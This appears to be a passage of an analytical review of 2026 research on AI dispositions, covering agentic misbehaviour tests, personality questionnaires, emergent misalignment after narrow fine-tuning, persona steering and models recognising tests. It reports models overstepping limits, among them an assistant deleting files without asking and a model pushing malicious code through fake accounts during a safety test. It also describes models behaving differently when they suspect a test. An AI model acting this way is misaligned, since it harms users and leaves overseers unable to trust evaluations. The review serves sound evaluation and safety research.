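The models misbehaved in 21% of all runs, but that figure is almost useless for estimating how often they misbehave in ordinary use. Early versions of the environments usually produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers adjusted them until some appeared. Such adjustments can create false effects. If researchers keep rewriting a scene that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because they tuned everything else to the original scene. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

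The formula can predict the effects of feature combinations that nobody tested, provided that the features' individual effects add up. The researchers found no exceptions in a brief, narrow search. Predictions about new environments are much less certain, because the 11 environments are variations on only six scenarios, and the huge number of runs therefore covers few distinct situations.

The newest Claude models in the study were especially sensitive to goal conflict, but mainly because of a single environment, the one with the unsent email. There they often asked the user to confirm the request, which may have been sensible. When the researchers left out four environments where the misbehaviour was debatable, the effects of goals became much smaller for the more capable half of the models. Claude Opus 4.5 also voiced at least a suspicion that it was in a test in 30% of the transcripts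 checked for this, so its behaviour may not carry over to real work.

### Personality questionnaires

An easier way to study a model's dispositions is to give it a questionnaire designed for people. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people.

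The inventory contains statements that point in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent who tends to choose high numbers whatever the statement will agree with both. If F is the average answer to the first type of statement, R is the average answer to the opposite type, and m is the midpoint of the scale, then:

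**trait = m + (F − R)/2**

**response bias = (F + R)/2 − m**

Here are two invented respondents on a scale from 1 to 5, where m is 3:

| | F | R | Trait | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.5 | 2 | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| Model | 4.5 | 4 | 3.25 | 1.25 |

A questionnaire made up only of statements like "I worry about things" would rate an anxious system and one that tends to agree with any statement as equally anxious. This response bias acts like a mimic, because it produces the answers of an anxious respondent without the anxiety.

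People who agreed more with the anxious statements tended to agree less with the calm ones (a correlation of −.82), whereas models that agreed more with one type tended to agree more with the other as well (+.68). Across the five personality traits in the inventory, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five models gave the same number to every statement. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The ten proprietary models did better, but even leading ones such as GPT-5.4 gave noticeably different profiles on the two types of statement.

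Meyer and colleagues also used 24 measures of risk-taking, including choices between lotteries. Across all 29 measures, the models' answers seemed consistent when nearly every item pointed the same way, but not when the items were balanced. The correlation between balance and apparent consistency was −.95, compared with −.41 for people. Earlier researchers who found that a model answered a one-sided questionnaire consistently may therefore have measured only its preference for one end of the scale.

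That preference is itself a disposition, and Meyer and colleagues found its direction and size to be fairly stable within a model, particularly across similar questionnaires. The study therefore shows that the questionnaires mostly measured the wrong disposition, not that models have none.

The percentages also describe differences between models. If every model were equally and extremely agreeable, agreeableness would account for none of the variation. The trait scores in this sample mostly lay near the middle of the scale, which makes this explanation of the percentages less likely. But many statements, such as one about liking parties, make little sense for a language model, so a midpoint score on them is weak evidence about how it treats users. The researchers leave open whether better tests would find stable traits.

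### Advice in everyday dilemmas

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire statements into requests for advice. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who judged this case preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking at once.

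The study used 2,262 such scenarios to examine empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. Three people checked that each scenario was a real dilemma, and ten others chose between two courses of action. The researchers then told 25 models to commit to one option, sampled 20 answers per scenario from each model, and used another model to match each answer to an option.

When at least eight of the ten people agreed on an action, leading models still favoured the opposite action in up to 15–20% of scenarios. Some small models did little better than chance. When people were evenly divided, a typical model gave the same advice more than 90% of the time. Ten models from different families also agreed with one another at least 83% of the time on average.

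Agreement between different models is more informative than the consistency of a single model. Each person answered a scenario only once and might well have given the same answer 20 times, so a model that repeats its answer is not necessarily more rigid than a person. But ten people often disagreed about scenarios on which ten models agreed. Millions of users could therefore receive the same advice on questions people disagree about, whichever assistant they choose.

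The models' descriptions of themselves poorly predicted their advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared the two only in scenarios where fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that a strong social norm would not determine the answer. All 25 models rated their impulsiveness below 4 on a seven-point scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This does not prove that the models are impulsive in general, because the share of impulsive recommendations depends on which dilemmas the researchers included. It does show that developers who want to know what advice a model gives should ask it for advice rather than rely on its description of itself.

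These results are better evidence of how a model will respond to new requests for advice than a personality questionnaire would be, because the task is closer to what users ask. However, the model had to choose in a single exchange, so the results may not predict what it would say if it could hedge or ask a question. They also do not show which details of a dilemma matter. To learn why Grok 4 recommended the trip in the Iceland scenario, testers could change only the price, then only the time left to decide, and record when the advice changed.

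## When an AI system behaves differently in a new context, has its disposition changed?

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to tidy its shared files. During the day, the assistant almost always asks before deleting anything. The company then adds a night shift, with an instruction not to interrupt staff, and the assistant starts deleting files without asking. Whether the assistant's disposition has changed depends partly on what we mean by "the assistant".

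### The glass and the box

Voudouris and colleagues point out that "a model" can mean the trained weights alone, the weights with their instructions and safety filters, or a whole product with search tools and fact-checkers. They compare this to a glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, but anyone who shakes the box is testing the glass and the box together. A model may write harmful text that users never see because a filter removes it. The model's disposition to write such text is unchanged, but the model and filter together are disposed to show users less of it.

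On their view, no single choice of system is always correct, and testers need to say which system they mean. Tests of one system can also help predict how another will behave. A violent shake can break a glass inside its box, so it helps to know both how fragile the glass is and how much shock the box absorbs. Likewise, testing a model without its filter shows what users might get if they got past the filter.

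The disposition could also belong to a persona, a character that the model adopts. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that people can recognise across conversations and interpret as a character with beliefs, values and traits. The table shows how the description of the night shift changes with the bearer chosen.

| Bearer | What the new instruction does | Has the bearer's disposition changed? |
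|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | Forms part of the stimulus | No |
| The model with its instructions | Changes the bearer | Yes |
| The persona | May bring out a different persona | No, if another persona is now acting |
| The whole product | Changes one of the product's settings | Yes |

A single conversation can also involve several bearers, because some products switch models partway through. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". Its internal activity represented "rabbit" before it began the line. If a product switched models after the first two words, the new model would receive those words but not the plan to end on "rabbit", and might end the line with "habit" instead.

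Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation involves two minds in succession, if it involves any, whereas the philosopher David Chalmers favours treating it as one continuing individual. We can ascribe dispositions without choosing between these views, because a glass, its box and the two together can all have dispositions at the same time.

### How much comes from the model?

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) tried to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the persona. It gave each of five language models five prompts: a neutral one and four that described a utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate assistant. The 25 combinations of model and prompt answered open-ended questions and judged one another's answers for kindness, with authorship hidden. The final scores gave more weight to judges that scored well themselves.

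The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for 21%. Chang and colleagues concluded that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. Their calculation used this formula:

**total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' averages**

They credited the first part to the persona and the second to the model. But the first part also includes cases where the same prompt affects different models differently, as in this invented example:

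| | Neutral prompt | Empathetic prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Model B | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Both models average 4, so the formula attributes 100% of the variance to the persona. But the average score is also 4 under each prompt. The empathetic prompt makes A kinder and B less kind, so neither the prompt nor the model alone explains the scores.

The 21% is also hard to interpret alone. If someone assigned the 25 scores to the combinations at random, the models' share would still average 4/24, or about 17%. The result could be much stronger than chance if most of the 79% came from effects that the prompts had on all five models, but the two percentages do not show whether it did.

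The split also depends on which prompts the researchers chose. Adding a cruel persona would probably increase the persona's share, while using five slightly different polite ones would reduce it. It may depend on the trait as well. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models one-sentence identities, such as "You are a philosopher." These barely changed the models' ratings of how good or safe the world is, but had larger effects on their answers to a survey about subjects such as human nature and morality. The identity that changed the most answers was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes.

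Prompting and training can produce nearly the same behaviour. Chang and colleagues tested a small Llama model that scored 1426 for being loving. Its score rose to 1579 when its prompt included a description of a loving character, and to 1573 when it was instead given training based on the same description. Removing the prompt would return the prompted model to its original behaviour, but the trained model would need further training to get back there.

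### Five descriptions of one change

The company could describe what happened on the night shift in at least five ways, and further observations could help it choose.

| Description | What it means here | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower stimulus condition | The assistant was only ever disposed to ask when someone was available to answer. | It also stops asking by day when nobody is online, and asks at night when somebody is. |
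| Masked disposition | It is still disposed to ask, but the instruction blocks this. | It asks again once the company removes the instruction, and until then it shows other signs of caution, such as making backups. |
| Lost disposition | It is no longer disposed to ask. | It still deletes without asking after the company restores the daytime conditions. |
| Mimicked disposition | It was never disposed to ask, and something else produced the questions. | The daytime prompt contains a sample question that the assistant was copying, and the questions stop when the company deletes the sample. |
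| Different bearer | Another system does the night work. | The records show that a cheaper model runs at night, and the daytime model asks even on the night shift. |

The company could also say that the assistant has *gained* a disposition to delete files without asking. Restoring the daytime conditions would test this too. However, a loss or gain can last into a new conversation only if something persistent, such as the weights or a memory file, has changed.

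Masking and a narrower stimulus condition are the hardest explanations to tell apart, as with Lewis's example of a poison and its antidote. The backups are some evidence of masking, because they suggest that the assistant's caution still affects what it does. But the assistant might have a separate disposition to make backups. For prediction, it is more useful to find out which feature of the night shift matters, as psychologists did when they described children as aggressive after a particular kind of event. If the absence of staff is what matters, the assistant will probably delete files without asking at weekends too, even without the instruction.

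The malicious-code incident during the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test shows how researchers can check such a description. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, which suggests a narrower disposition to attack only people it thinks are not real.

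But its reasons for thinking so were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This is evidence against the narrower description, but it isn't conclusive because a model's answer to a direct question may differ from the assumption it acts on during a task.

### Emergent misalignment

Further training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on many others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

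In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably a better estimate of the rate on other questions, because nobody had picked the 48 for their striking results. The rate also varies between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports about 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for GPT-4.1.

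Two controls helped to identify the cause. According to Beckmann and Butlin, models trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers, so training on code was not enough to cause misalignment. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The misalignment seems to have depended on what the code implied about its writer's intentions.

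Training on other narrow datasets has similar effects. Turner and colleagues produced misaligned models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. These studies used different questions and judges, so their rates do not show which dataset is the most harmful.

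Removing the misalignment can be harder than it looks. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on three possible remedies:

- mixing harmless examples into the training data;
- training the model on harmless examples afterwards;
- "inoculation prompting", which means openly asking for the bad behaviour during training, so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks.

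All three could hide the misalignment from general tests but leave it intact on prompts resembling the original training. A tester who asked only general questions would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the disposition, when it still had one with a narrower stimulus condition.

### Personas as a causal basis

A common explanation is that the training changes which persona the model adopts. Language models first learn to continue all sorts of human writing, which involves imitating many characters. Developers then train them to act as a helpful assistant by default. A malicious character might write code with unexplained security flaws, so training on such code could move the model towards that kind of character in every kind of conversation. In 2026 work that *Knowingly Wrong* also describes, Soligo and colleagues argue that training produces this broad change more easily than a narrow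 one.

Some of the evidence comes from inside the models. A model represents what it reads or writes as long lists of numbers, and researchers can find a "direction", a pattern of change in these numbers, that is associated with a trait. Adding or subtracting that pattern while the model runs is called steering. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models and found that training on misaligned data strengthened patterns related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Steering with individual patterns made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web pages for text related to these patterns, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

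Nadaf looked for a persona in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected the description of the speaker. The differences were similar across four unrelated topics, and Nadaf combined them into a small set of directions.

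| Experiment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful training | 27.7% |
| The same training with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| No harmful training, but with the persona directions added | Up to 45.4% |

Removing or adding random directions of matching size did not have these effects. Identifying a causal basis requires this kind of evidence, which shows what happens when researchers change only the suspected cause. But removing the persona directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the broad misalignment may have failed to appear because the harmful training had not worked at all. The steering result has a different weakness, which is that a strong artificial push might act as a mimic, producing misaligned answers by a route that ordinary training does not use.

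The result of the most informative control also did not replicate in Nadaf's model. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the same code presented as teaching material. The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measurement of how the first step of training would change the probabilities of good and bad answers.

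The idea of a single evil persona is probably too simple. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a larger Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the harmful versions described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems. Attributing a hypocrite's persona to the second group would explain very little if the theory allows a new persona for every pattern of behaviour.

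If the persona account is roughly right, harmful training gives a model a new disposition using parts it already has. Nadaf's original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts at ordinary questions, so it had at most a very weak disposition to give them. But it already contained the directions that could produce them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence. Misalignment varied across questions, and a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

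### Trained to refuse

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for phishing emails. One could say that the model is disposed to help with such requests but something blocks it, or that it is not disposed to help with them. A separate filter that deleted the emails after the model wrote them would be like the box around the glass. A trained refusal is more like the squeezed surface of toughened glass, because it is part of the model.

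Choi and Handfield would consider the model's whole internal state and conclude that it is not disposed to help. Clarke could reply that the model still has whatever allows it to write such emails, just as the strong man in his example keeps his muscles. Choi and Handfield could accept that the model is still *capable* of writing them. The dispute is about whether it also has a propensity to help that the refusal training holds back.

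Training a model to stop refusing does not clearly pass Tugby's test for a blocked disposition, because changing its weights could create a new inclination as well as remove an old obstacle. Subtracting a direction from the model's activity is more like unscrewing the safety device from Tugby's robot, Batfink. But if this brought out a different persona, the help would come from that persona and would not show that the old one had been disposed to help all along.

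Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who identified a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model prefers a task. In the default assistant persona, the direction was strongly active for creative writing and only weakly active for writing a phishing email. In an evil persona, it was strongly active for phishing. If the direction measures inclination, the default assistant seems to have little inclination to write phishing emails, rather than a strong inclination that is being suppressed.

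This supports Choi's description of the assistant persona, but it does not settle how to describe the weights. The same weights may be disposed to produce a phishing email after a prompt that brings out another persona. A user who only wants to know how the assistant will answer can reasonably say that it is not disposed to help with phishing. A developer who plans to release the weights publicly has to consider every persona that others could bring out.

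### When a model recognises a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that current models often recognise when they are being tested. This limits what testers can infer about ordinary use, because the test itself may be part of the stimulus condition that produces the behaviour they observe.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of tasks that it takes to be tests and in 10% of all other tasks. It recognises 80% of tests, and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. The rates of rule-breaking are:

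- **In tests:** 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 2.1%
- **In real use:** 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.5%

Running more tests of the same kind would make the 2.1% estimate more precise but no closer to 9.5%. If testers knew which tests the model had failed to recognise, they could look at those alone and find a rate of 10%. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. If half the recognised tests in this example were misclassified as unrecognised, the measured rate for the unrecognised group would be only 3.4%.

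Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model could recognise every test and still be perfectly invariant. Counting how often a model recognises tests therefore does not show how misleading the tests are, and cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much, or in which direction, recognising a test changes the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5.2.

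A model may behave worse in a test than in real use, for example if it thinks that nobody can get hurt. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports an OpenAI study in which models that scored high on "metagaming", or reasoning about how a test works, followed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem. UK AISI built a tool that imitates the work of a coding agent inside an AI company, and models were much less likely to consider that they might be in a test than they were with an earlier tool. Developers can also compare test results with records of real use, although those records may include few rare or dangerous situations.

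The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. When Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute repeated the July test, both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or recognised the test. Better training would mean that they have a weaker disposition to attack, but if they recognised the test, they may be just as disposed to attack as Mythos 5 when they do not suspect one. Evidence that they also behave well in situations they take to be real would favour the training explanation.
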